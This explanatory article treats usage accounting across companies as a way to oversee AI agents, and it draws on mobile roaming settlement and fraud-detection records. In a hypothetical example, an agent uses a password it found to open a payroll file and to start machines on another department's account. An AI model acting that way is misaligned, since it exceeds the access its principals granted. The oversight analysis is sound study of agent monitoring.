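# Accounting for AI Agents' Resource Use Across Organisations as a Means of Oversight

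## What it means to account for an agent's resource use across organisations

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling models, tools and services, with little human involvement. Each call uses something that belongs to somebody, such as computing power, a paid data service or money. Accounting for an agent's resource use means measuring this use and assigning it to whoever should be held responsible for it. This is ordinary bookkeeping inside one company, but it is harder when the agent buys from several, because each company measures only what it sold, in its own units and under its own customer numbers. Mobile operators had a similar problem when their subscribers began to travel, and their shared roaming records are the model for the idea that agents' usage records could be used for oversight as well as billing.

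### One task and three sets of records

Suppose a seed merchant asks an agent to find the fields in a county that a late frost has damaged. The agent plans the work with a language model from one company, buys satellite images from a second, and rents servers from a third to analyse them. In this invented example, it spends $15 on the model, $300 on the images and $60 on the servers.

The model company records three million tokens against the merchant's API key. A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that model companies use to measure and bill usage. An API key is a secret code that identifies the account a program is calling from. Anthropic, a large model company, provides similar records through its *Usage and Cost API*, which breaks token counts down by key, workspace and model, in intervals as short as a minute. The server company records four machines,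 their type, and when they started and stopped. The data company records sixty pictures and the card that paid for them.

Suppose the analysis program crashes on a damaged picture, and the agent responds by buying all sixty pictures again and starting four new machines. By evening it has done this four times. The data company sees five identical orders from one customer, perhaps for five offices. The server company sees twenty short machine rentals, which is not unusual, and the model company has sold a modest number of tokens. Nothing in their records connects the rentals to the orders, or either of them to frost. None of the three companies can tell which purchases belong to the same task, what the merchant asked for, or how much of the spending repeated earlier spending. The merchant may have a log of the agent's calls, but such logs rarely include prices, and the bills that do include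 them don't identify the task.

*The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) describes this gap mathematically. Let *I* be all the calls a company's agents make to models in a month, and *F* the rows on its bills. Billing is a function σ: *I* → *F* that merges many calls into one row, using only details the provider can see, such as the account, product and date. The company wants a function β: *I* → *B* that assigns each call to the piece of business it served. Nobody can work out β from *F*, because merging the calls removes the information needed. A forthcoming version of FOCUS, a common format for technology bills, is due to name the agent on the bill. That would help but wouldn't identify the piece of business, since one agent may work on thousands of orders in a month. Acharya gives the made-up example of a sales order that passes through four business systems and models on three clouds.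 The order costs 21 cents in AI, and no provider's bill would show that about 11% of this went on a failed attempt that the agent then repeated.

Engineers who design protocols for agents make the same complaint. A single request can set off several agents that use tokens from different providers, and *InterSAGE* (2026) points out that the cost is attributed to API keys instead of to the agents or the people who authorised the work. *Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a count of requests or tokens does not distinguish planning from tool use or from a subtask delegated to another agent. That text is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that writes the Internet's technical standards, and was set to expire on 8 November 2026.

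Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few yet build systems of connected agents on purpose. The frost survey, however, needs only one agent and three suppliers.

### Domains, usage records, settlement and reconciliation

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a system that works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result, and repeating. The loop matters for accounting because the number of calls isn't fixed in advance. A conventional program written to fetch sixty pictures will fetch sixty, but an agent decides after each result whether to make another call, so nobody can tell from its instructions how many resources it will use.

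A *domain* is a set of systems that one organisation runs under its own rules and records. The merchant and its three suppliers are four separate domains. The distinction between accounting inside a domain and accounting between domains is much older than AI agents. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) sets it out for computer networks. Inside a domain, the parties exchanging data trust each other and little data is lost. Between domains, a lot of data may be lost, the designer cannot assume trust, and each party typically needs its own copy of every record to prepare and check invoices.

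A *usage record* is a structured entry that states who used how much of which resource, where and when, such as "Merchant's account, four machines, 14:05 to 19:05". It need not contain a price. Zhang and colleagues keep the facts of use strictly apart from charging, and Aboba and colleagues also separate measurement from setting a price, which they call rating. This separation lets two companies agree on the facts of use even while they disagree about the price.

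*Settlement* is the payment of what organisations owe each other for recorded use. *Capability Internet* (2026) proposes a network design for agents in which each provider records what a task consumes, and a price or quota rule agreed beforehand converts that consumption into a charge. Settlement then clears the resulting debts, including those for work cancelled partway through.

*Reconciliation* is the comparison of two independently kept records of the same use to find differences. The glossary of the CPMI, the committee on payment systems at the Bank for International Settlements, likewise requires that the two sets come from two different entities. Acharya's version subtracts the cost of the calls a company recorded itself from the amount its provider billed:

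Δ = billed amount − Σ (cost of each recorded call)

In a hypothetical month, Δ comes to 7.4% of one provider's bill. Changed prices explain 1.1 points, timing 0.8, and idle reserved capacity 1.5. The remaining 4.0 points match no record, and turn out to come from a team that was calling a model company directly and paying with a corporate card. Bookkeeping can reveal unreported activity in this way only because the provider and the customer each keep their own books. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that when agents belong to different organisations, evidence for settlement cannot rest on records that a single platform stores.

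### What accounting does not establish

Network engineers have long separated three jobs that outsiders easily run together. Fajardo (2012), in *Diameter Base Protocol*, a standard for checking network users and recording their use, defines each in a line. Authentication verifies who someone is. Authorisation determines whether they may have the resource they ask for. Accounting collects information on how much they used, for billing, auditing, planning or the division of costs. Agents make two further neighbours important, activity logging and payment. Applied to the frost survey, the five look like this:

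| Function | Question | In the frost survey |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is this? | The server company checks that the request carries the merchant's key |
| Authorisation | What may it do? | The merchant's account may rent up to ten machines |
| Activity logging | What did it do? | The agent opened a picture, ran a program and wrote a file |
| Accounting | How much did it use? | Four machines for five hours |
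| Payment | Has the money moved? | The merchant's bank transfers $60 |

Logging and accounting overlap the most, since a usage record can be one line of a log. But many logged actions, such as deleting a file, use almost no resources, and a record of three million tokens used doesn't show what the agent did with them. Payment can also be separate from accounting, since a customer on a flat monthly fee pays the same amount regardless of recorded use.

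*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows as areas to explore, but not metering. A company could therefore follow all the resulting guidance without learning how much its agents consume.

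The converse matters more for oversight. An agent's resource use can be properly recorded and fully paid for even when the agent was not authorised to do what it did. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Communication Networks* that knowing which agent began an interaction does not settle whether it had permission or whose account should be charged for the use. The draft by Zhang and colleagues includes a similar rule. Its "accounting context", which links the records of one task, must not count as proof of authorisation unless it points to verifiable evidence of authorisation.

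The two functions can still work together. Aboba and colleagues note that where large bills can build up quickly, a network may make authorisation depend on the customer's ability to pay, and meter readings then help determine what the user may do next.

### Runaway activity and unauthorised activity

An agent's use of resources can go wrong in two ways. *Runaway activity* is use that continues or multiplies beyond what the responsible party intended. *Unauthorised activity* is use of any size that the responsible party or the resource's owner did not permit. The responsible party is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who answers for it, here the merchant. Reid and colleagues compare this party to a manager who answers for a team's actions.

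The frost survey can go four ways. In the first, which involves only runaway activity, the agent buys the same pictures all night because its program keeps crashing. The merchant had allowed it to buy pictures and set no limit, so every purchase is permitted even though the total is absurd.

Or the agent comes across a colleague's password in a shared folder and uses it to open the payroll file, looking for the names of field staff. This takes a few hundred tokens, which cost a fraction of a cent. The act is unauthorised, but it uses too little to count as runaway by any sensible measure of quantity.

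In another version, the agent uses the same password to reach a different department's server account, starts two hundred machines there and leaves them running. Its use of the account is both unauthorised and on a scale nobody intended.

Finally, the merchant asks for the same survey, extended to the whole country and the past ten years. The bill is forty times the usual amount. The merchant wanted the work, approved the budget and was entitled to the data, so the job is neither runaway nor unauthorised, even though its bill may well be the largest of the four.

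A usage record shows how much an agent used. To sort these cases, somebody has to compare that amount with what the responsible party intended and with what that party and the resource owners had allowed. Both facts have to come from other sources.

### The argument for accounting as oversight

Reid and colleagues use "oversight" to mean keeping agent activity visible enough that the humans responsible for it can interpret it and intervene. They warn that some failures arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. Usage records are an appealing place to look for such failures because sellers of computing and data already meter their customers to bill them. Metering also does not require reading an agent's messages or inspecting its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues advise against sending prompts or tool outputs across domains unless somebody has authorised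 it and the purpose requires it.

The argument is that if organisations kept comparable usage records and combined the records for each task, somebody could notice and stop an agent that is out of control or acting without permission. Five conditions must hold for this to work in a particular case.

1. Somebody can trace the use to a responsible party. An API key or a card number is a start. The argument needs the chain to continue from there to a person or organisation that answers for the agent, even where one agent has passed work to another.

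2. The records arrive in time. The reporting delay is the time between the use of a resource and the arrival of its record at the party that can act on it. Anthropic gives its customers a typical figure of five minutes after a request finishes, with occasional longer waits. How short the delay must be depends on how fast the damage grows. Aboba and colleagues made the same observation about fraud: the longer the processing takes, the more money is at risk.

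3. Abnormal use stands out. Somebody, or some program, must be able to tell the night of repeated purchases from the ten-year national survey by looking at the records, together with whatever is known about the customer's habits and plans.

4. Harmful activity consumes enough metered resource. The harm has to leave a mark on a meter, and the mark has to be large or odd enough for the third premise to have something to work on. The payroll file is the kind of case that tests this.

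5. Someone has both the reason and the power to act. In the frost survey the merchant loses money on every repeated order and the data company earns it, while the server company can switch off its own machines and no one else's. The argument needs at least one party that receives the warning, stands to gain from heeding it, and can cut the agent off or make another party do so.

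## How mobile operators record and settle roaming use

When a mobile subscriber travels abroad, the *visited operator* is the company whose network they use, and the *home operator* is the company that has them as a customer. Like the data company in the frost survey, the visited operator knows exactly what it supplied but almost nothing about the person who used it. It does know which home operator has to pay, and it sends that company itemised records, often daily.

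### A call from Bergen

Suppose a customer of an American operator is on holiday in Norway and phones a restaurant in Bergen on 3 June, talking for 4 minutes and 10 seconds. The caller and amounts are fictional, but the steps follow operators' standards, contracts and billing software.

Her phone holds a SIM card from the American operator. The card stores a secret key and an International Mobile Subscriber Identity (IMSI), a number whose first digits identify a country and an operator. The Norwegian network can therefore identify her operator before she dials, and it can check with the American operator that the card is genuine.

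When she hangs up, a switch in the Norwegian network writes a *call detail record*. 3GPP's *Circuit Switched (CS) domain charging* (2021), part of the technical standards for mobile networks, uses the broader term "charging data record". Such a record identifies the user, session and network equipment, and lists the resources and services the session used. Hers contains her IMSI, the number she dialled, the time and 250 seconds of use, but no price yet.

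If she had talked all day, the switch could have written several records. 3GPP's *CS domain charging principles* explains that with only one record at the end, a subscriber could keep a connection open for weeks without a credit check. So the switch can close a partial record every hour, for example, and open another with the same call reference and the next sequence number. With hourly records, losing one costs the operator at most an hour of revenue. An agent that works on one task for days raises the same problem, since a record written at the end would come too late to stop the agent.

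The Norwegian operator's billing system separates visitors' records from its own customers' records and prices the visitors' records at the *inter-operator tariff*, the wholesale price in the contract between the two operators. If the tariff is 0.20 SDR a minute and every call is rounded up to a whole minute, the call costs 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 SDR. (The SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies.)

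Next, the operator puts the priced call into a *Transferred Account Procedure* (TAP) file, along with that day's other use of its network by the American operator's customers. Operators have used TAP since 1991. The engineering blog Nick vs Networking describes an example file, which contains codes for the sender and the recipient, a sequence number, the currency, the number of records and their total charge, followed by the records themselves. Each record gives the amount used and the amount charged, so the recipient can check the rounding. An operator that takes more than 30 days to put a record into a file can no longer charge for it. In this example, the file with the Bergen call is number 412 and contains 2,000 records worth 1,600 SDR.

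Operators can send these files to each other directly or through a *data clearing house*, a company that exchanges and summarises TAP files on their behalf. Using one, an operator with 300 partners can maintain one connection instead of 300. A *financial clearing house* handles invoices and payments. The operator keeps its obligations when it uses either kind. Vodafone's *Summary of Terms and Conditions of Direct Access Agreement* makes this clear for the exchange of data.

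Once the American operator has accepted the file, it can bill its customer. Oracle's manual for its telecom billing software (2026) describes three ways to set the price. The operator can pass on the wholesale charge unchanged, add a mark-up, or calculate its own price from the recorded use. With a mark-up of 25% and an exchange rate of $1.40 to the SDR, the call appears on her bill at $1.75.

Payment between the operators takes longer. Under Vodafone's terms, the visited operator sends its invoice within 12 days of the end of the invoicing period, and the home operator pays within 45 days of the same date. If the period is the month of June, the invoice is due by 12 July and the money by 14 August. Suppose the American operator's customers ran up 48,000 SDR in Norway that month, while the Norwegian operator's customers ran up 30,000 SDR in the United States. The two companies offset the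 amounts:

48,000 − 30,000 = 18,000 SDR

The American operator pays the difference in a single transfer. That amount reflects the 1.00 SDR charge for the restaurant call, but the charge can be identified only from the records.

If the American operator thinks the invoice is wrong, it has 14 days to object, and the two sides then have 30 days to agree. The operator may withhold the disputed amount only if it is at least 5% of the invoice, here 2,400 SDR. Otherwise it must pay first and dispute the charge afterwards.

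### How the home operator rejects a faulty record

Vodafone's terms make the home operator liable for its customers' charges as shown in the TAP file, so an error in the file can change the amount it owes. In 2001 the industry added the *Returned Accounts Procedure* (RAP), which GSMA's *IDS B2B Interfaces* describes as an automated and standardised way to handle such errors. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, maintains both TAP and RAP.

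A RAP file returns the rejected records to the visited operator with an error code. The number returned depends on the fault. If file 412 lacks a required block, such as the one with the totals, the American operator returns all 2,000 records. If 12 records lack a required field, it returns those 12 and processes the other 1,988. The Norwegian operator corrects the 12, reprices them and sends them in a later file. It also has to cancel the amounts it had already entered for them against the American operator's account, or it would charge for the same calls twice.

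The home operator can check four main things:

| Check | What it looks for | What follows from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Missing blocks or fields, invalid values, totals that don't add up | The home operator returns the file or the record |
| Sequence | A gap or a repeat in the file numbers | The home operator reports the gap, or spots the repeated file |
| Tariff | A charge that differs from the contract | The standard allows the home operator to return the record |
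| Duplicates | The same call in two records | The home operator can reject the second one, if it has switched the check on |

Sequence numbers let the American operator detect missing files. If file 414 arrives after file 412, the operator processes it and reports that 413 is missing. On a day when none of its customers use the Norwegian network, it still gets an empty notification file with its own number, so it can tell a day without roaming from a lost file. If nothing arrives for seven days, Oracle's software can send the visited operator an alert and repeat it weekly until a file comes. By contrast, when the seed merchant receives no usage record from the server company, the merchant can't tell whether the agent has rented no machines or the record is late.

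The tariff and duplicate checks are less dependable in practice. Oracle's manual lists many checks from the TAP standard that its validation module does not run, including the comparison of each charge with the roaming contract. An operator that wants this check has to program it or compare the charges separately. The search for duplicate call records is available but off by default. Other vendors' products may do better, but operators do not necessarily perform every check in the standard.

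Even together, the four checks would not show that the call took place as recorded. The home operator uses the TAP records to verify the visited operator's invoice, but the visited operator wrote both. If the Norwegian switch had counted 450 seconds instead of 250, the file and the invoice would still agree. For a traditional call, as 3GPP notes, the operator gets all its information from a single record. Checking the invoice against the TAP records is therefore weaker than reconciliation. The American operator has to rely on its customer to complain and on its partner's wish to keep the contract.

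For prepaid calls, however, the visited operator sends the call data during the call, and the home operator immediately prices the call and deducts the money from the customer's balance. When the TAP record arrives later, the home operator can compare it with its own record of the call.

### From priced calls to aggregated reports

TAP works well for people who make calls but rather badly for electricity meters, vehicle trackers and other connected devices, because these produce many records that are each worth very little. Some of these devices also roam permanently, using SIM cards from a single operator.

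Suppose a Dutch operator supplies the SIM cards for 200,000 electricity meters in Norway. Each meter sends four readings a day and uses 2 megabytes a month. If every reading produces a record, the Norwegian operator has to price 24 million records a month. At €1 per gigabyte, it earns €400 for the 400 gigabytes the meters use.

The real numbers are much larger. The Fast Mode's *Billing Charging Evolution to Provide 5B Operator Revenue Opportunity* reports a forecast by the consultancy Kaleido Intelligence that more than 530 million permanently roaming devices will each use under 10 megabytes a month in 2027. Even when they send no data, these devices keep signalling their location to the network, which takes up capacity that a price per megabyte doesn't cover. BEREC (2026), the body of European telecom regulators, suggests that operators could instead charge a flat price per device or charge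 by the number of machines connected in a month. At €0.05 per meter, the Norwegian operator would earn €10,000.

The GSMA considers TAP "here to stay" but too complex and rigid for connected devices and 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Its *Billing and Charging Evolution* introduces a settlement process, BCE, for these uses. BCE is optional, and operators can run it alongside TAP.

The main change is that under BCE the visited operator adds up the use and then prices the totals, whereas under TAP it prices each call and then adds up the prices, as Gullstrand explains for the GSMA in *Revamping roaming for the future*. The network's own records go into a usage data report, which gives totals for each service. A billing statement applies the contract's prices to those totals, and an invoice or similar charging document follows. For the meters, the usage report might contain the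 line "200,000 active SIM cards, 400 gigabytes", and the billing statement the line "200,000 × €0.05 = €10,000". Operators can also use the format to exchange detailed records where they have a business need for them.

The home operator can do without call-by-call files because visited networks increasingly route a roaming customer's data back through the home operator's own equipment. The home operator can then measure the use itself, so it no longer needs the visited operator's records to bill its customers. It can also check the visited operator's totals against its own. If the Dutch operator counted 380 gigabytes and the Norwegian operator reports 400, they can look for the source of the 20-gigabyte difference before they argue about price. GSMA lists the ability to reconcile usage, charges or both among the benefits of BCE. In a press release distributed by PublicNow (2024), a vendor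 also promises faster dispute resolution and lower clearing-house fees, though it has a commercial interest in making these claims.

BCE therefore works well with an independent check of the total, but its report contains less detail. Suppose a thief takes the SIM card out of one meter and uses it to download 5 gigabytes. The monthly total rises from 400 to 405, which could be the effect of a cold month, and the flat price per device doesn't change. Only a record of each card's use would show what happened, and under BCE that record will usually be the home operator's own. Similarly, if suppliers reported only monthly totals for AI agents, a company that logs every call its agents make would lose little, but a company without such a log couldn't tell which agent had misbehaved.

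The change is gradual. Kaleido Intelligence's *Why BCE is the Cornerstone* gives February 2026 as the implementation date for version 2.0. In March the roaming services company Syniverse announced that it was the first such provider to comply, according to TMCnet's *Syniverse Becomes First BCE Agent to Achieve GSMA BCE 2.0 Compliance* (2026). The new version lets operators share the total value of their invoices without disclosing how they calculated it, which matters to companies that treat their prices as secret. The French group Orange has hundreds of roaming agreements and, Gullstrand reports, will move the simplest first.

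### What the system rests on, and what AI services have

Roaming settlement depends on an identity that the home operator issues, contracts between pairs of operators, a common format, and a home operator that has to pay for what its subscribers use. AI services already have some of these.

**Identity.** A SIM card works on every network with which its home operator has an arrangement, and the IMSI on the card identifies the operator to bill. Under SWAN's *Reference Offer for Direct Wholesale Roaming Access* (2025), the standard contract of a Slovak operator, the home operator pays for its customers' use. SWAN has a strong reason to authenticate every SIM card, because the home operator does not have to pay for use that SWAN allowed without authentication unless the home operator manages to collect the money anyway.

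AI services have no general equivalent of the SIM card, because the seller usually issues the identity. The seed merchant has one API key from the model company and separate accounts with the other two suppliers, and none of the three recognises the identities issued by the others. A hundred agents can also share one key.

Two operators sign a contract covering prices, liability and disputes before the first subscriber arrives. SWAN can ask its partner for a forecast of the next twelve months' traffic and for a bank guarantee based on it. SWAN's contract covers only temporary travel, and a SIM card that spends 91 days on its network within four months counts as permanently roaming. Operators don't always need a direct contract with each other. iTecSpec's *Automatic Roaming Agreements*, a copy of part of a 3GPP standard, describes a chain of roaming brokers between the two networks. Each party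 that lets the subscriber through accepts charges up to a credit limit with its neighbour, and each then pays the next.

European Union regulation supports these contracts. BEREC's guidelines require operators to grant all reasonable requests for roaming access and to publish a standard offer. An operator can't refuse a request because its billing system is inadequate, and it needs the regulator's permission before it ends a contract over abuse.

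AI services have only a partial equivalent. The merchant has a contract with each of the three suppliers, usually on the supplier's standard terms, but the suppliers have no contracts with one another, so none of them has to recognise another's customer or hand over a record.

TAP gives every operator the same fields, codes and procedure for returning errors. The GSMA also runs tools for exchanging tariffs and obtaining official exchange rates, so both sides can calculate a charge from the same figures. For AI, FOCUS provides a common format for bills, but the format that Zhang and colleagues drafted for usage records is still a proposal. A merchant who finds a faulty line has to take it up with each supplier separately, because the suppliers share no error procedure like RAP.

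The American operator owes the Norwegian operator the 1.00 SDR even if the woman who phoned the restaurant never pays her bill. This gives the American operator a reason to check the files, return the faulty ones and limit what its customers can spend. The Norwegian operator doesn't know the woman and doesn't need to, because it is giving credit to a company with a bank guarantee instead of to a tourist.

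In the frost survey, the merchant pays each supplier directly, so no company both receives itemised records from all three suppliers and has to pay them even if the merchant doesn't. For the satellite images, the closest equivalent is the bank that issued the merchant's payment card. It knows the merchant, pays the data company and collects the money later, but it sees only the seller and the total, not that the payment was for sixty pictures. Cloud companies that resell other firms' models, as Amazon does, see use in much more detail and put it on one bill. But this covers only what passes through their own platform, and the merchant bought the images elsewhere.

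## How mobile operators use roaming records to catch fraud

A home operator has to pay for whatever its subscribers use abroad, so it needs to find out quickly when a stranger has a subscriber's SIM card. TAP files, the priced records behind the monthly invoice, can arrive too late for this. Operators therefore exchange a second set of records just to catch fraud, which contain less information and arrive sooner.

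### Calls that pay the caller

Suppose somebody steals the phone of the American operator's customer on Friday evening, two days after she called the restaurant in Bergen. The thief can use her SIM card for *international revenue share fraud*, in which a caller runs up charges he will never pay on calls to numbers whose provider gives him part of the revenue from every minute.

*Understanding and Detecting International Revenue Share Fraud* (Sahin and Francillon, 2021) describes three parties to the fraud. A number provider advertises phone numbers on the web and promises a payout for each minute of calls to them. Most are ordinary mobile or landline numbers in countries that are expensive to call. A caller dials some of these numbers from a stolen SIM card, a SIM card obtained under a false name, or a hacked office telephone system. A dishonest phone company along the route then diverts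 the calls to the number provider instead of delivering them to the country dialled.

The diversion works because an international call usually passes through several transit companies. Each one chooses the next, often by price, and none of them sees the whole route. The dishonest company attracts calls by offering an unusually low price. In an example that Sahin and Francillon give, a customer pays $1 for a call, and the money travels like this:

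| Party | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's operator | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Honest transit company | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Dishonest transit company | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Number provider | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Caller | $0.10 | – | $0.10 |

The customer's operator would have kept only 20 cents on the honest route, so the cheap route looks like a bargain. The caller's 10 cents is all profit as long as somebody else pays the dollar.

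Even if nobody pays the bill for a call, the operator that accepted the call must pay its wholesale carrier, according to TransNexus' *International premium rate number market*. Roaming adds another operator to the chain of payments. The Norwegian operator pays to have the thief's calls carried abroad and charges the American operator, which owes the money because the SIM card was genuine. The American operator can't collect from the thief and will have trouble collecting from the customer whose phone was stolen.

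Roaming also gives the thief more time. iTecSpec's *Fraud management overview* warns that customers abroad may exceed their credit limits or keep using a service after their home operator has suspended it, because the home operator depends on another company's network. Sahin and Francillon add that fraudsters choose to roam because call records may take a while to reach the home operator. Fraudsters also prefer weekends, when fewer people are watching.

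To catch diversions in progress, the two researchers monitored 10,000 unused numbers belonging to an operator in a small European country. Nobody had any reason to call these numbers, yet in five days in January 2017 they received 117 calls from 48 countries. These were calls that nobody had managed to divert. Around the same time, the researchers placed 30 test calls from Germany to their own numbers. Somebody answered all 30, and the researchers were charged for an average of a minute and a half per call, but none of the calls reached the equipment set up to receive them.

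### From a daily list to records within four hours

The older defence is the *High Usage Report*, a list of visitors who have spent more in a day than a threshold the two operators set in their roaming contract. According to Oracle's *Roaming Manager Reports*, each line gives a subscriber's IMSI, the times of the first and last call or other event, the number of events and their total price in SDR. If the threshold were 100 SDR, the thief in Bergen might appear as 96 calls between 20:04 and 23:58 for a total of 413 SDR. When no visitor has passed the threshold, the visited operator sends an empty notification, as it does with TAP.

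A longer version of the report breaks the calls down by destination country and marks calls to premium-rate numbers with a special code. Most of the thief's calls would not get this code and would appear simply as calls to Latvia or Cuba. Sahin and Francillon collected 3.1 million numbers that providers of this kind had published for test calls, and none was in the range that the telecoms industry reserves for international premium-rate services.

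The report's main weakness was that it could take 36 hours to arrive. A thief who started on Friday evening could continue until Sunday morning before the American operator learned of the fraud. The GSMA therefore recommended that its 700 member operators move to *Near Real-Time Roaming Data Exchange* (NRTRDE) by 1 October 2008. Under NRTRDE, the visited operator sends its records within four hours of a call ending.

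With NRTRDE, operators also send records of all visitors' calls, whereas a High Usage Report covers only visitors who have passed the threshold. The home operator then decides which calls look suspicious, which it is better placed to do because it knows its own customers. According to Oracle's *Detecting Roaming Fraud Using NRTRDE*, the records resemble TAP records but leave out the charges, which follow later in the TAP file, so that the home operator can analyse them quickly. An NRTRDE file holds at most 1,000 records. As with TAP, the files carry sequence numbers and the home operator reports faulty records. Its software also logs when each file arrived.

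Four hours is the maximum, and some companies were faster from the start. Channel Futures (2007) reported that one vendor's service would check and pass on 90% of call data within 10 minutes of receiving it. However, Oracle still supplies High Usage Reports for operators whose partners have not adopted NRTRDE.

### What a shorter delay is worth

A simple formula gives the home operator's exposure. Suppose the thief spends at a steady rate *r*. The record that will give him away reaches the home operator after a reporting delay *d*, and the operator then needs a response time *t* to notice the record, decide that it shows fraud and block the SIM card. The thief spends for the whole of both periods:

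loss = *r* × (*d* + *t*)

A real case gives an idea of the size of *r*. In a small European operator's call records from late 2014, Sahin and Francillon found a SIM card, probably from a stolen phone, that somebody had used in Spain to make 539 calls totalling 6,577 minutes in a little over 59 hours. That is 111 minutes of calls per hour, so some of the calls must have overlapped. At a made-up wholesale price of €0.90 a minute, *r* is about €100 an hour.

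If the operator responds within two hours of receiving the record, the loss falls from 100 × (36 + 2) = €3,800 under the old system to 100 × (4 + 2) = €600 under the new one. Other response times give different savings:

| Response time | Loss with a 36-hour delay | Loss with a 4-hour delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3,600 | €400 | 89% |
| 2 hours | €3,800 | €600 | 84% |
| 12 hours | €4,800 | €1,600 | 67% |
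| 48 hours | €8,400 | €5,200 | 38% |

The price per minute doesn't affect the last column. The reduction is always 32 ÷ (36 + *t*), so it can't exceed 89%, and it shrinks as the operator gets slower. An operator that leaves its fraud desk unstaffed for a weekend loses most of the benefit.

In 2008 the industry expected roughly the maximum reduction in fraud. In *SECURITY*, a magazine article written before the October deadline, Bergen Henegouwen wrote that NRTRDE promised to reduce roaming fraud "by up to 90 percent". He was an executive at Syniverse, which sold a system for it, and he offered no measurement. The software company CBOSS also cited a 90% reduction in losses, which it attributed to estimates by a group called the Fraud Forum. The figure is so close to the 89% drop in delay that it looks as if it was calculated from the delay alone, ignoring response time, though neither source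 explains where it came from.

*TDC achieves near real-time roaming fraud protection with Capgemini*, a case study of the Danish operator TDC, also forecast a saving, but a more modest one of up to 75%. The formula gives 75% when the response time is about 6 hours and 40 minutes, which seems realistic for a company with no staff working overnight.

The Spanish case suggests that response times could be much longer. It took place six years after the deadline, yet the fraud lasted 59 hours. If the home operator was by then receiving records within four hours, most of that time was response time. Sahin and Francillon think the fraud may have gone on so long because the victim did not cancel the SIM card. Some years after NRTRDE was introduced, the vendor in VanillaPlus' *Operator saves $7m per year with roaming anti-fraud product from Starhome* blamed roaming fraud on both the four-hour wait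 and the time the home operator's software took to react. The vendor was selling a remedy, and its diagnosis deserves more attention than its figures, because it said the remedy had cut one operator's fraud costs "by about 600%", which is impossible.

The formula also assumes that the thief keeps stealing at the same rate however the operators respond. A gang that has six hours instead of 38 can use six or seven stolen SIM cards at once and take about the same amount. It can also slow down. At €2 an hour, a hacked line would cost its owner only €48 a day, which might stay below any daily threshold, but the total after a month would be €1,440. Sahin and Francillon expect some fraudsters to spread out their calls in this way, particularly from hacked office systems, but point out that this reduces their profit. The slow method doesn't suit a stolen phone, because its owner will usually report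 the theft.

### Who pays when the records are late

Under the liability rule introduced with NRTRDE, a visited operator that doesn't deliver a record within the four hours is liable for any fraud in the calls concerned, Bergen Henegouwen explains. If the record arrives on time, the home operator bears the loss, as it did under the old system.

Say the thief in Bergen makes calls from 20:00 on Friday to 08:00 on Saturday at €100 an hour. The Norwegian operator delivers the records for the first six hours on time. Then a server fails, and the records for the last six hours arrive late. The American operator has to pay €600 for the first six hours, and the Norwegian operator can't recover the €600 for the last six.

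The rule gives each company a reason to shorten the part of the delay that it controls. The visited operator pays if it sends its records late, and the home operator pays for every hour between receiving a record and acting on it. Without the rule, a visited operator would have little reason to buy faster software, since it would collect its charges even if its records were late. The TDC case study lists release from liability as a benefit of the new system, along with lower fraud losses.

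The log that Oracle describes records when each file arrived, which is the evidence such a rule needs. Operators have little room to dispute an arrival time, though they can still argue about whether a call was fraudulent.

### How well call records reveal fraud

Even when a record arrives in time, the operator has to recognise that it is suspicious. The simplest method is to compare the dialled number with a list of numbers fraudsters are known to use. The GSMA keeps such a list for its members, and Sahin and Francillon tested the method with the 3.1 million test numbers they had collected.

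Their data came from the same small operator and covered 689,015 international calls by 6,289 users over three months. They identified four cases of fraud, which the operator later confirmed: the SIM card in Spain and three hacked office phone systems. Together these accounted for 3,084 fraudulent calls. Flagging every call to a number that matched a test number, ignoring the last two digits, caught 63% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flagged 0.12% of legitimate ones. Ignoring the last four digits caught 82% of the fraudulent calls but wrongly flagged almost 6% of legitimate ones.

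They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on eleven features of each call. Some describe the destination, such as how many test numbers its country has and how close the dialled number is to one of them. Others describe the caller's recent behaviour, such as the time since the previous international call. The program does not need information that becomes available only when a call ends, so an operator could in principle use it to block a call before anybody answers. It caught 96% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flagged 0.26% of the legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 98%.

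False alarms would make up a larger share of the program's alerts in practice than in the test, which used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate calls. In the operator's full data, fewer than one call in 200 was fraudulent. If the same error rates held there, 100,000 calls would include about 450 fraudulent ones. The program would catch about 430 of these and also flag about 260 legitimate calls, so more than a third of its alerts would be false. A fraud team could probably handle that, but it could hardly handle the roughly 5,000 false alarms that an earlier method would produce on the same calls, because that method had to flag 5% of legitimate calls to catch 87% of the fraud.

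Sahin and Francillon also tested the program on fraud it had not seen, which is harder to detect, by training it on three of the cases and testing it on the fourth. It caught all 110 calls from one hacked office system, but only 308 of 539 calls (57%) from the Spanish SIM card, with no false alarms in either test. For the SIM card test, the program was trained on office systems, and a thief with a stolen phone behaves differently.

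The share of calls flagged, 57%, doesn't show how much of the loss the program could have prevented, because an operator needs only one alert to investigate a SIM card and block it. An alert on one of the first few calls could have prevented nearly all of the damage, while alerts that began on the second day would have prevented little. The time of the first alert would be a better measure, but the researchers do not give it. Their figures are also only a rough guide, because they come from four cases at one operator.

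The program relied most on features of the destination country and least on the caller's own history. So it depended mainly on outside knowledge of where fraudsters get paid, and the call records would have been far less useful without that knowledge.

### Recognising machines on a visited network

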